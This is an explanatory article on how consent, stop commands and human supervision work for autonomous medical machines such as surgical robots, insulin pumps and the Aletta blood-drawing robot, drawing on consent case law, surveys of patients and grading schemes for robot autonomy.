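# Consent, instructions, stopping and handover when AI systems act on a patient's body

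## Which machines act on a patient's body, and who is in charge of them

Some medical machines cut, inject, stimulate, dose or move a patient without a person guiding them from moment to moment. Robots mill bone to fit a knee implant, insulin pumps automatically adjust doses overnight, and in August 2026 the United States authorised a robot that finds a vein and puts a needle into it. Conversational software increasingly links these machines with the people around them by explaining a procedure or passing on a command.

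"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve, or can interrupt, what an automated system does. The phrase covers both a surgeon who moves every instrument herself and a nurse who occasionally glances at three robots on a screen. Human oversight consists of the patient's consent, the commands a machine accepts, the explanations people get, the signal to stop and the stop itself, the handover of control, and the work of the person watching. How each part works depends on the kind of machine and who holds each role.

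### A blood draw with the nurse in another room

A patient arrives at an outpatient clinic for a routine blood test and sits down at a robot. A loudspeaker carries the voice of an AI assistant (conversational software that explains a procedure, relays commands to a device or guides a person through the steps). The assistant tells her where to rest her arm, answers her questions, and can pass the commands "start" and "pause" to the robot. The robot finds a vein, inserts a needle, fills the tubes and puts on a bandage. A nurse in another room watches this robot and two others on a screen.

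The case is imaginary, though most of its parts exist. The nearest real machine is the Aletta, built by the Dutch company Vitestro. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 19 August 2026 for adult outpatients. Under the FDA's terms, a supervisor trained in drawing blood starts each session, remains available throughout, and may oversee up to three machines. The FDA's description does not include the talking assistant or the separate room.

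Four roles matter here. The patient is the person whose arm the robot works on. The operator sets up and commands the machine. The supervisor watches it, on site or remotely, and takes over when needed. The manufacturer is not in the clinic, but its engineers decided in advance how clear a vein must look before the needle moves and what happens if the arm jerks. The robot and the assistant hold none of these roles, even if the assistant speaks fluently.

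One person can hold several of these roles. On the Aletta, either the patient or the supervisor may press the start button, so a patient who presses it is also the operator at that moment, although she cannot judge whether the tubes are in the right order. The nurse is an operator while loading the tubes and a supervisor a minute later. An adult who wears an automatic insulin pump at home is patient, operator and supervisor, and when she falls asleep, the pump keeps dosing with nobody operating or supervising it. A patient who faints while using the Aletta cannot press anything either. Any safeguard that relies on "the operator" therefore has to specify who that is at that minute and what state they are in.

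### Four kinds of machine

The most familiar surgical robots are instruments that a clinician moves continuously. In the standard example, the da Vinci system from the American company Intuitive Surgical, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot's instruments follow her hands. If she lets go, the instruments stop moving. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classes da Vinci as a leader-follower system, which performs no task automatically.

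Other robots carry out a whole step while a person supervises. Think Surgical's TSolution One makes a plan for the individual patient's hip or knee, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. The AquaBeam system removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after the surgeon completes a treatment map. The Aletta and the robot in the imaginary clinic also belong in this group.

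A closed-loop device measures something in the body and automatically adjusts treatment, often for months. Automated insulin delivery for diabetes is the most familiar example. ViCentra (2026), a company based in the Netherlands, announced one such system in May, with first deliveries planned there and in Germany over the summer. The system combines ViCentra's own Kaleido patch pump, a dosing algorithm from Diabeloop and a glucose sensor from Dexcom, so "the manufacturer" of a single treatment can be three companies. The wearer controls the system from her own smartphone instead of the dedicated handset she previously needed.

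Some assistants only speak or relay commands. A chatbot that someone consults on her phone the evening before a biopsy has no sensor on her body and no way to touch it. It can affect her only through what she or a clinician decides to do next. Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Software intended to diagnose or treat a particular person generally counts as a device, while general information about how a blood draw goes usually need not. A consumer health assistant may therefore explain a blood draw without having any authority over how it is done.

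The assistant in the imaginary clinic can also send "start". A misheard word can then move a needle, so it makes little sense to assess the talking software separately from the robot. A chatbot could also gain this kind of control without anyone planning it. When an insulin pump is controlled from an ordinary smartphone, its controls are on the same device as any chatbot the owner has installed, and only the design of the software separates the two.

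### The loop, and who closes it

An insulin system is the clearest example of a closed loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. The control algorithm, a set of rules in software, compares the reading with a target and calculates a dose. The pump delivers the dose and is the actuator, the part that does something physical. The patient's body is the fourth element. Its glucose level changes in response to the dose, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle begins again.

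The difficulty lies in the delay. Suppose the target is 6 millimoles of glucose per litre, the reading is 10, and the rule gives half a unit of insulin for each millimole of excess. The pump delivers 2 units. Five minutes later the reading is still 10, since injected insulin needs an hour or more to reach its full effect, and the rule calls for another 2 units. After half an hour of this the patient has received 12 units where 2 would have done, and her glucose will fall dangerously low. (The numbers are illustrative, though not outlandish.) A usable algorithm has to subtract the insulin that is still at work:

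dose = K × (reading − target) − insulin still active

Here K is the patient's sensitivity setting, half a unit per millimole in the example. At the second reading the formula gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the pump gives no dose. Real algorithms also forecast glucose levels and switch to a fallback mode when the sensor fails. But even this simplified version shows why a person cannot supervise such a device by approving each dose, because they would have to make a decision every five minutes, day and night, and a single dose seldom looks wrong on its own.

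All four kinds of machine can be described as a loop with a sensor, an algorithm and an actuator. With the da Vinci, the surgeon closes the loop. Her eyes are the sensor, her judgement is the algorithm, and the robot is only the actuator. The Aletta draws blood within a few minutes, using near-infrared light and ultrasound as sensors, software to pick the vein, and a needle as the actuator. If a chatbot can only talk, its only actuator is the person listening to it.

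Little of this requires artificial intelligence in the current sense. Lee and colleagues found that most autonomy in surgical robots came from closed-loop control, and that only two of the robots they examined had machine-learning features reported to the FDA. Those features helped with tasks such as steering the camera and taking measurements. The marketing for three more robots mentioned machine learning, but their FDA summaries did not.

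### Grading autonomy

A level of autonomy describes how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task a machine does without a person. Roboticists took the idea from self-driving cars. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* sets out a version with six levels: no autonomy (0), robot assistance (1), task-level autonomy (2), supervised autonomy (3), high-level autonomy (4) and full autonomy (5).

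Lee and colleagues applied a five-grade variant, without Level 0, to every moderate-risk surgical robot that the FDA cleared between 2015 and the end of 2023. They identified 49 robots from 37,981 database records. Forty-two of these, or 86%, were at Level 1, under the surgeon's continuous control. Four were at Level 2, able to run preprogrammed actions for a specific task. Three were at Level 3, which they reserved for machines that generate a strategy for the individual patient: the TSolution One, a prostate biopsy robot called iSR'obot Mona Lisa, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles. None were at Level 4 or 5. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical testing data, including all three at Level 3.

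That count is nearly three years old and one researcher did the screening, but it is still the one people use. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a later review, repeats the 86% figure as current.

The same machine can receive different grades in different articles. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the future of the operating room, places robotic bone milling, laser eye surgery and stereotactic radiosurgery (which destroys a target in the brain with focused radiation) at Level 4. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at Level 3. It is undisputed that the surgeon approves a plan and the machine then carries it out on living tissue without a hand on the tool. Lee and colleagues graded mainly by how much of the plan came from the machine, while *Surgery 4.0* gives more weight to the unaided cutting. A hospital policy of "no system above Level 3" would therefore ban bone mills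 under the *Surgery 4.0* grading and allow them under Lee and colleagues' grading.

A more useful scheme is in IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment by the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises it as splitting autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. Lee and colleagues fairly object that the scheme is purely technical and neglects how surgeon and robot interact, but using it still means asking who performs each function. Here it is applied to four of the machines above.

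| Machine | Generates the option | Selects it | Executes it | Monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot arms, following the surgeon's hands | Surgeon |
| TSolution One | Planning software | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon at the table |
| Aletta | Device | Device | Device | Onboard sensors, plus a supervisor with up to three machines |
| Automated insulin delivery | Algorithm | Algorithm | Pump | Device alarms and the wearer |

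The most informative column is "Selects it". A surgeon reviews the plan for the particular bone before the TSolution One cuts it. According to the FDA, someone presses the start button on the Aletta, a blood-drawing robot, before it looks for a vein. If it finds a suitable one, it inserts the needle, and if not, it makes no attempt. No person approves the puncture site. By this measure, the Aletta leaves less to human decision than the most advanced surgical robots in the 2024 review.

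That may well be reasonable, since a badly placed needle in the arm usually causes a bruise, while a badly milled femur means another operation. Lee and colleagues caution that levels of autonomy do not classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. A machine with a high autonomy grade is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and brain surgery can still be dangerous when the machine's grade is low.

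The FDA's terminology has also changed. Since 2015 the agency had preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to make the point that cleared systems had no autonomy. In its public register, the *TPLC* database, it defines a robotic blood collection system, the Aletta's new device category, as one that may work "in an automated or autonomous manner". The category is in Class 2, the same moderate-risk class as the surgical robots.

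### What clinics use in late 2026

Surgeon-controlled robots are in routine use. Bone mills, eye lasers and radiosurgery machines carry out approved plans on patients every working day, and automated insulin delivery is an ordinary consumer product. Blood-drawing robots are at an earlier stage than the August headlines implied.

The Aletta has had a CE mark, which permits sale in Europe, since 2024. Accounts differ on how widely it is used there. The journalist Charna Albert reported in 2025, citing a Vitestro executive, that the device had made more than 6,000 draws and was in routine clinic use in several European countries. A year later, LabMedica's *Autonomous Robotic System Receives FDA Authorization for Blood Collection* (2026) described "clinical and pre-commercial use" in Europe. LabMedica's account is more recent and fits better with the limited European release that the trade outlet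 MedTech Dive reported. In the US, the device is authorised but not yet on sale. According to LabMedica, Vitestro plans a multicentre US trial before the device goes on sale, and the Chicago hospital group Northwestern Medicine has announced that it will take part.

The published evidence on the blood draw robot comes from ADOPT, a 2025 trial in three Dutch outpatient departments, which epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) summarizes. The robot scanned 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110, whom staff sent to a phlebotomist. It succeeded at the first stick in 94.5% of the other 1,633, compared with published rates of 93% to 97% for trained American phlebotomists. Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws. All were mild, and faintness was the most common.

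The 94.5% figure excludes patients whom the machine passed over, and including them lowers it to 88.5%. The FDA's wording has the same condition: success was comparable to or better than that of humans "when it proceeds with a stick". Vitestro's industry-funded trial also had no comparison group, so the human figures come from other studies of other patients. Neither limitation makes the machine look unsafe. It should decline a doubtful vein, and first-stick success among patients who described their own veins as difficult was 92.7%, where human rates typically run from 75% to 85%. But a clinic that uses these robots still needs someone who can draw blood by hand for the roughly one patient in sixteen whom the machine passes over, and for any patients on whom it tries and fails.

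That somebody is presumably the supervisor, who otherwise has less to do than before. According to MedTech Dive, the supervisor still confirms the order of the tubes, checks that they are full and responds to the machine's alerts. Luuk Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer and the trial's lead author, compared the arrangement to supermarket self-checkout in Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026), and added that supervisors would also reassure and monitor patients. In *Aletta brings autonomous robotics into routine blood collection*, Shroff (2026) seems right to describe the authorisation as a move from software that interprets and advises to a machine that performs the procedure, and to call its initial scope deliberately narrow.

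### The humanoid surgeons had surgeons

In July 2026, news outlets around the world reported that humanoid robots had performed surgery, but surgeons were controlling the robots. Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, had the strongest headline, although the line beneath it explained that skilled surgeons had controlled the robots' movements remotely. According to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, those surgeons were at a console beside the operating table, so doctors were present.

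Engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego used teleoperated humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The university's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one operation by a humanoid with a human surgeon assisting at its side, and another by two humanoids working together. Staff had to recalibrate the robots several times, and both procedures took much longer than they would have on existing surgical systems. The team's stated goals include an autonomous surgical assistant, but they did not test one.

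Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, tested the Unitree G1, an inexpensive commercial humanoid, with ordinary keyhole instruments. The robot's hand lagged the surgeon's by about 156 milliseconds, just over the 150 considered desirable in earlier studies. The instrument tip strayed by 1.3 millimetres on average along a straight line. Around a circle 80 millimetres across, it strayed by 10.4 millimetres, compared with about 1 millimetre for clinical robots under calibrated conditions.

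Shanglei Liu, one of the senior authors, told the university's press office that the humanoid was just as precise as an existing surgical robot. The results of one bench task support this. When 18 volunteers moved rubber rings between pegs, their error score was practically the same with the humanoid (4.53) as with a research version of the da Vinci (4.59), and both did better than hand-held instruments (7.03). The results for circles count against his claim, and they matter because a surgeon working around a bile duct has to make curved movements too.

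In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) used a teleoperated G1 humanoid robot to hold the endoscope, a camera on a tube, while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. They wrote that the robot's operator met the cognitive demands "for now".

Remote control concerns where the person in charge is, while autonomy concerns who decides the next movement. The San Diego surgeons sat within a few steps of the animal and decided every movement. In the imaginary blood draw, the nurse is in another room and decides almost nothing unless an alert comes up. A human-looking robot with a surgeon at its console is therefore at Level 1, like the da Vinci, and the plain box that draws blood is far more autonomous.

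Robots have operated autonomously on soft tissue, though so far on animal tissue. The research robot SRT-H has operated on gallbladders taken from pigs. The Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot says its Toumai robot completed key steps of a bile-duct operation on a live 30-kilogram pig, including clamping the duct. The Daily Tribune reported this company statement under the headline *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, which overstates the company's claim of "key steps." For chest surgery, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

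The gap between these experiments and the machines already in clinics comes largely from how the target behaves. A bone mill or an eye laser runs an approved sequence on a target that staff have fixed in place or registered beforehand. A gallbladder slides, bleeds and changes shape as the instruments pull on it, so no one can approve the whole sequence in advance. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) describes a programme at ARPA-H, the US federal health research agency, that aims to spur the development of autonomous surgical robots. If such robots reach patients, a surgeon's signature on a plan will cover much less of what the machine does.

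## What the patient consents to, and how consent is withdrawn

The patient also gives approval, often without signing anything. For an ordinary blood draw, she holds out her arm and the phlebotomist takes that as agreement. The gesture is enough because both of them know what comes next. In the imaginary clinic, where a robot picks the vein and the nurse watches from another room, a patient who holds out her arm may be agreeing to something she does not expect.

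### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid when a person who has the capacity to decide gives it voluntarily and with enough information.

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors in the UK must presume that every adult has it. They can conclude that a patient lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the patient unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means, even by blinking or squeezing a hand. The impairment can be temporary, so a patient may lose capacity under sedation and regain it when the drug wears off.

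It is harder for an observer to tell whether consent is voluntary. *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy*, an analysis of posts by forum users, describes women who agreed to an outpatient hysteroscopy (an examination of the womb with a small camera) largely because it seemed the only timely way to get a diagnosis. Fear of an illness does not invalidate consent, but a clinic could put similar pressure on its patients if a robot were available to draw blood this morning and the phlebotomist had no appointments for three weeks.

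In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court set the present standard for what doctors must tell patients. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (Pruski, 2024) quotes the court's test. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk, and of reasonable alternatives and variants of the treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this patient would.

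Suppose a blood draw carries a very small risk of numbness in the hand for some days. Most patients wouldn't worry about that, but a violinist with a concert that evening would, and once she has mentioned the concert, whoever takes her consent has to tell her about the numbness. A fixed list of risks with percentages cannot meet the second half of the test, because that half depends on what the patient has told the staff about herself. The British Society of Gastroenterology's *BSG Guideline for obtaining valid consent for gastrointestinal endoscopy procedures* (2023) was an update prompted by this ruling and by later guidance from the doctors' regulator, both of which stress understanding the patient's values. The United States has no single standard. Pruski notes that some states require physicians to disclose what a reasonable physician would, and others what a reasonable patient would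 expect to hear.

If a patient never agreed to the kind of procedure a doctor performed, she may have a claim for battery (unlawful touching). If she agreed to the procedure but the doctor didn't tell her about a material risk, her claim is for negligence.

### What a machine adds to the conversation

An ordinary consent conversation covers the procedure, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives. Who performs the procedure usually needs little discussion, because the patient assumes the surgeon does. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), states that when a machine carries out a step on its own, patients must also understand the division of labour in the operating room. It recommends that surgeons explain whether the system advises,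 navigates or takes part in the operation, and how the surgeon can check and override it. Surgeons should also cover the risk of malfunction, the risk that skewed training data produce a poor recommendation for this patient, and their own experience with the system. They should be ready to discuss going without the AI, including any available data on how the outcome might differ.

The white paper is stricter than usual practice on training and suggests that hospitals consider certifying surgeons for particular AI tools. If an uncertified surgeon did not disclose this to a patient who then came to harm, the omission could count as a failure of informed consent even though the operation itself met the usual standard.

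In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) discuss a fictional patient who worries that a machine will be operating on her at certain moments, even though her surgeon is in the room throughout. In their view, the surgeon must tell her when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon does during them, and must also admit that nobody can say exactly how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions.

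For a blood-drawing robot like the Aletta, all this would take about a minute. Staff would tell the patient that the robot chooses the spot without anyone's approval and that its supervisor may be watching other machines too. They would also say how often the robot fails to find a suitable vein or misses the vein. The patient can ask for a phlebotomist instead if one is on duty.

Staff will be tempted to replace that minute with a comparison ("it's just like a normal blood test"), which can leave patients unprepared. In the hysteroscopy study, one woman wrote that staff had told her the procedure was like a smear test. She found it far more invasive, was unprepared for how long it took, and fainted afterwards. Another woman learned only later that there had been at least one alternative, which she thought she would have preferred.

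### Whether AI needs a disclosure rule of its own

Pruski thinks existing law is enough. He starts from the view that *Montgomery* concerns risk. He is not sure that a keyhole operation performed by a robot would count as a different treatment from one performed by a human surgeon if the risks were the same. He also doubts that a dislike of robots counts as a risk of the procedure.

Pruski also considers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data law that the UK also applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. Such decisions can use health data only if the patient explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and suitable safeguards are in place. So patients must already be told about the software when no human has meaningful input. When a clinician has meaningful input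 and the software adds no material risk, Pruski sees no general legal duty to mention it. He would rather protect patients by having regulators test the technology than by lengthening the consent process. He also thinks hospitals may one day be unable to offer care without AI, just as they do not offer manual versions of processes they have automated.

Chappell and Teven disagree, at least for new technology. For AI that the FDA has not approved, they propose either an ethics board's approval or a special disclosure on the consent form. They doubt that a patient can give true informed consent to a procedure that clinical experience has not yet shown to be safe. If a patient understands that the AI-assisted operation would probably go better and still refuses it, the surgeon should perform the standard one or refer her to someone who can.

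The two positions end up close together for a machine like the Aletta. Pruski wrote in 2024 that cases requiring disclosure were largely confined to science fiction, such as the automated surgery in the film *Prometheus*. Two years later, a robot on sale in Europe selects a puncture site without human approval. By his reasoning, a European clinic should probably tell patients that the robot chooses the site, if a needle in the arm counts as a significant effect.

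They disagree more about a machine whose risks match a human's. Pruski gives an example that is awkward for his own position. A patient who agrees to surgery may assume that a qualified practitioner will perform it. If a skilled vet operated instead, flawlessly and with the surgeon's approval, the vet could still face a claim of battery. Evidently it can matter who operates even when the result is the same. Pruski answers that medical devices may acquire a status that justifies their use without the patient's explicit agreement. That seems right for a blood pressure cuff, but less convincing for a machine that selects and carries out an invasive step, because the patient has no reason to expect a machine to do this.

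Equal risk is also less common than people who make this argument assume. In the Dutch trial of the Aletta, the robot seemed to do better than people usually do on difficult veins, though the comparison is rough. A woman who usually needs three attempts would want to know that, and *Montgomery* entitles her to hear about the alternative whether the robot does better or worse than a person.

### What patients want to know

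For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The video interviews took place between April and July 2025 and typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Each began with a short introduction to current robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development. The interview guide left out the term "AI" so that patients would think about the physical robot.

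Of the participants, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. Willingness depended on what the robot would control. It was 43% for instruments (46% in the abstract) and 14% for decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over everything, including changes of plan such as halting the operation. Every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present.

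The researchers also gave participants a list of 18 topics and asked which they would need to hear about before deciding. Forty-nine of the 50 chose how the robot would be used, followed by unexpected complications (88%) and the team's experience with robotic surgery (86%). The level of autonomy, how the surgeon would handle a system failure, and the alternatives to a robot were each chosen by 74%. Only 22% wanted to know about payments between the surgeon or hospital and the manufacturer. Several participants compared the robot to a trainee, whose involvement they would also expect a surgeon to disclose.

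Wu and colleagues conclude that informed consent needs a "renovation", but their study only partly supports this. The participants were 50 volunteers from one hospital, out of 572 people the team had approached, and they were considering a hypothetical operation. Ticking a topic on a list also takes little effort, so a high score does not show that the information would change anyone's decision. The near-unanimity about the robot's role is harder to dismiss, and it bears directly on what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Eight of the 50 did not know whether a robot had taken part in their own surgery, which also supports the conclusion that consent needs to change.

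A survey of spine patients in Los Angeles gives Pruski more support. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026) reports questionnaires collected from 116 people at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center between May 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 101 were attending a first consultation and 15 had already had robot-assisted surgery. When asked to choose between otherwise identical operations by surgeons they trusted, 85 (73%) had no preference about the robot, 18 preferred to have it and 13 preferred not to. If the average patient sets the standard, the use of a robot in itself hardly matters. The second half of the *Montgomery* test protects the 13 who preferred not to have it, but only if someone finds out who they are.

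The same survey leaves some doubt about what the 85 had in mind. Eighty respondents (69%) thought a robot could perform most or all of the operation, with 60 answering "most" and 20 "all". Spine robots mainly help surgeons plan, line up a trajectory and place screws and other hardware, so this may be a serious misunderstanding.

The survey asked, "How much of the surgery do you think can be performed by the robot?" Patients could read "can" as asking what the technology is capable of, rather than what will happen in their own operation. "Performed" is even less clear, because with a da Vinci, the surgeon-controlled robot, the arms make every cut inside the patient but the surgeon decides every cut, so "all" and "none" are both defensible. The form had no "none" option, and the researchers had no record of testing whether patients understood the questions. Even among the 15 patients who had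 had the surgery, eight answered "most" or "all", and three were unsure whether a robot had been involved.

The 69% is fairly good evidence about the word, though only weak evidence about patients' beliefs. A consent form that says a robot "performs" or "assists with" an operation leaves the patient to guess the details. The form would be clearer if it stated separately who makes the plan, who approves it, what moves the instrument, and who is watching.

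### An angiogram that stopped and started again

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al* (1993) sets out doctors' duties to a patient who changes her mind during a procedure, though the case did not involve a robot.

Giovanna Ciarlariello began to hyperventilate during her second cerebral angiogram, an X-ray examination in which doctors inject dye to show the brain's blood vessels. She asked for the procedure to stop. It later resumed with her consent, and she was quadriplegic afterwards. She sued several doctors and two hospitals. The trial judge rejected her claims of negligence and battery against two of the doctors, Marilyn Keller and Robert Greco. She died after the trial, and her estate appealed to the provincial appeal court, which dismissed the appeal, and then to the Supreme Court.

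Giving the court's judgment in April 1993, Justice Cory held that when a patient withdraws consent during a procedure, the doctors must stop unless stopping would seriously endanger her. She may then agree to continue, but that agreement must also be informed. The doctors must tell her about any material change in the risks of continuing, or in circumstances that could alter how she weighs the benefits and drawbacks. What they must disclose is judged objectively, by what the patient would want to know about significant risks at that point. If there is a dispute, the doctor must prove that the patient understood the explanation.

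The estate still lost. The court affirmed that the patient's consent to the resumption was informed, which defeated both the battery claim and the claim that the doctors had told her too little. At that point the doctors had to tell her only what had changed since she first agreed, so they did not have to repeat the whole consent process. The injury, though terrible, did not show that her consent was defective, because a patient can validly consent to a risk that then comes true.

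Canadian judgments do not bind courts elsewhere, but their reasoning is useful for a machine with a pause function. A pause is a temporary interruption from which the procedure can resume without a full restart. Engineers tend to see resuming as a technical matter and let the robot continue once the fault has cleared. If the procedure was paused because the patient objected, whoever presses "resume" must first have her agreement and know what has changed. The blood-drawing robot's needle may have come out, for example, so continuing would mean a second puncture. A log entry showing "resume" at 10:04 would prove that somebody pressed a button, but in a Canadian court the doctor would still have to prove that the patient had understood.

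The exception for serious danger also calls for human judgement. A blood draw can almost always be abandoned safely, but leaving a knee replacement with the bone half milled would endanger the patient. In that case, the surgeon may have to stop the robot and bring the operation to a safe point by hand.

### A sedated patient says stop

Patients are often awake but sedated during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and some ask the doctor to stop. In an older survey, Ward, Shah and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 100 specialists from the British Society of Gastroenterology and 100 patients who had undergone the procedure under sedation.

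Of the 59 eligible consultants who replied, one would stop after a single request, 51 would stop if the patient asked repeatedly, and seven would finish regardless. One of those seven nevertheless believed that a sedated patient can make a rational decision. Of the 51 patients who gave usable answers, 25 thought the doctor should stop immediately.

The consultants' habit of waiting for a second or third request meant that patients who were capable of deciding had to repeat themselves. But only about half of the people who had undergone the procedure called for an immediate stop. Some of the others may have wanted to avoid having to come back and start again.

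Under current British professional guidance, an endoscopist whose patient objects during a procedure should stop first, then find out what is wrong and whether the patient has the capacity to withdraw consent. If she appears to have capacity, sedated or not, and clearly wants the procedure to end, the endoscopist must end it immediately unless that would expose her to serious harm. If the endoscopist judges that she lacks capacity, continuing may be justified in her best interests. Where stopping would put her at risk, the endoscopist may continue until the risk has passed. Staff should record the withdrawal, and every unit should have a policy on it. These recommendations rest mainly on law and expert agreement, since there are few clinical trials on consent.

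Stopping first suits a robot because it cannot tell whether a drowsy patient has weighed her options. It can pause at her first objection and leave a person to assess her capacity. Patients lose little by this, since the procedure stops for those who meant the objection, and those who were only reacting to a cramp can carry on after a minute's reassurance. How a machine recognises an objection, and what it should do when the patient is silent, are separate engineering problems.

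In most of the UK, a sedated patient who later forgets a conversation may still have had capacity when she spoke, because the capacity test requires her to retain the information only long enough to decide. This helps answer the argument doctors might make that she will not remember the conversation anyway. Scottish law also requires that she be able to remember having made the decision.

### Instructions in advance, children and proxies

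Some patients know they will panic and might tell the doctor before sedation, "If I say stop, ignore me and finish." Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast.

The closest legal precedents concern patients who refused treatment in advance, rather than patients who asked for it to continue even if they later said "stop". In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor had given a transfusion to an unconscious woman who carried a card refusing blood. He was not satisfied that the card still expressed her view. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 for battery. Her earlier refusal counted because she could not speak for herself at the time of the transfusion, and because it forbade others to touch her. An instruction to ignore "stop" differs on both points, since it would authorise touching a patient who is objecting at that moment.

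The principle in *Ciarlariello* suggests that while the patient still has capacity, her present words should prevail, and her earlier instruction cannot cancel her right to withdraw consent. If sedation has taken away her capacity, the doctor has to act in her best interests and consider what she wanted beforehand, so the instruction becomes useful evidence. Someone therefore has to stop the procedure, at least briefly, and assess her capacity before relying on the instruction. For this reason, a robot should not have a setting that disables the patient's stop control at her request. She can achieve much the same by asking staff to keep the pause short and encourage her to go on.

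Someone else may have to consent on a child's behalf. In the UK, doctors presume that 16- and 17-year-olds have the capacity to consent to an endoscopy. A younger child can also consent if a trained practitioner confirms that the child is competent. Otherwise, someone with parental responsibility decides. If a young person refuses treatment, British endoscopists are advised to seek legal help. Courts have sometimes overridden a refusal even when the minor was mature. Harmon's *Body Blow* examines a 2009 Supreme Court of Canada decision about a mature minor whom doctors had treated against her will.

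That decision offers little support for holding a frightened ten-year-old in front of a blood-drawing robot. Her parent's consent makes the procedure lawful, and her objection does not legally withdraw it. But the reasons for pausing are the same as for an adult, since she may be in pain or about to pull her arm away, and a routine test can usually wait. The Aletta's US authorisation avoids the problem for now by covering only adults, but the problem remains for automated insulin delivery, which children with diabetes also use.

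A proxy decides for an adult who lacks capacity, for example under a lasting power of attorney in England. In Britain the decision must serve the patient's best interests, take account of her earlier wishes, and restrict her future options as little as possible. Before a machine starts, the clinic has to know who the proxy is and how to reach them, so that staff have someone to ask when something changes.

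Proxy cases also show that stopping is not always the cautious choice. *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli*, a law review article, discusses a Supreme Court of Canada ruling on Ontario's consent statute. The majority held that withdrawing a ventilator is itself a treatment that requires consent when death is the likely outcome and the patient will receive palliative drugs. Switching off a machine that keeps someone alive may therefore require consent, just as switching it on does. According to the article, the ruling left a good deal unclear, including whether it could entitle patients to treatments that doctors do not offer.

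### A consent record that a machine could read

Clinics record consent on forms meant for people to read. On Queensland Health's *Coronary Angiogram* form, which is typical, the patient confirms that she was able to ask questions, that staff will seek separate consent before recording her for training or research, and that she may change her mind at any time, even after signing. A robot cannot use such a form, and it starts when somebody presses the button, regardless of what is written there.

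A clinic could also keep part of the consent in a form that the robot checks before it acts. Endoscopists already work with the underlying idea. They are supposed to define the extent of consent beforehand, include any treatment they can reasonably expect to need, and go no further unless holding back would cause immediate harm. For the blood draw, a record on those lines might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the blood draw |
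|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Scan the left arm, insert one needle, fill three tubes, apply a bandage |
| Limits | Inner elbow only; one attempt; no images kept for training |
| Expiry | When the bandage is on, when the patient leaves the chair, or after 30 minutes |
| Events that require asking again | No suitable vein; a failed attempt; an extra test; a wish to continue after an objection |
| Who asks | A trained member of staff |
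| Withdrawal | By the patient, at any time, without a reason |

The robot would apply a simple rule before each step:

may act = permitted AND within limits AND not expired AND no unanswered question AND not withdrawn

If any of these is false, the robot does not begin the step. Suppose the patient agrees at 9:00. At 9:04 the robot scans her left arm and finds no suitable vein. The right arm is outside the limits, so the robot waits while the nurse comes in and asks. The patient agrees to the right arm, and the nurse adds it to the record. At 9:09, with the needle in, the patient says "stop". The record now counts as withdrawn, and the robot ends the procedure in the way its designers judged safest. A few minutes later she feels better and wants to finish. Because the needle is out, finishing means another puncture, and the nurse has to tell her so before making a new entry.

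Withdrawing permission should be easier than giving it. To widen the permission, a member of staff has to identify the patient, explain the change and make sure the patient understands. The patient should be able to withdraw it with one word. If the machine mistakes some other word for "stop", the clinic loses a minute, which is much less harmful than putting a needle in someone's arm because the machine mistook a cough for consent.

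The talking assistant in the clinic could detect an event and call the nurse. It should not take the new consent itself, because obtaining a "yes" meets none of the conditions British guidance sets for delegating consent. Endoscopists may delegate consent to nurses, but only to those who have completed training in which someone watches them take it, and the endoscopist remains responsible.

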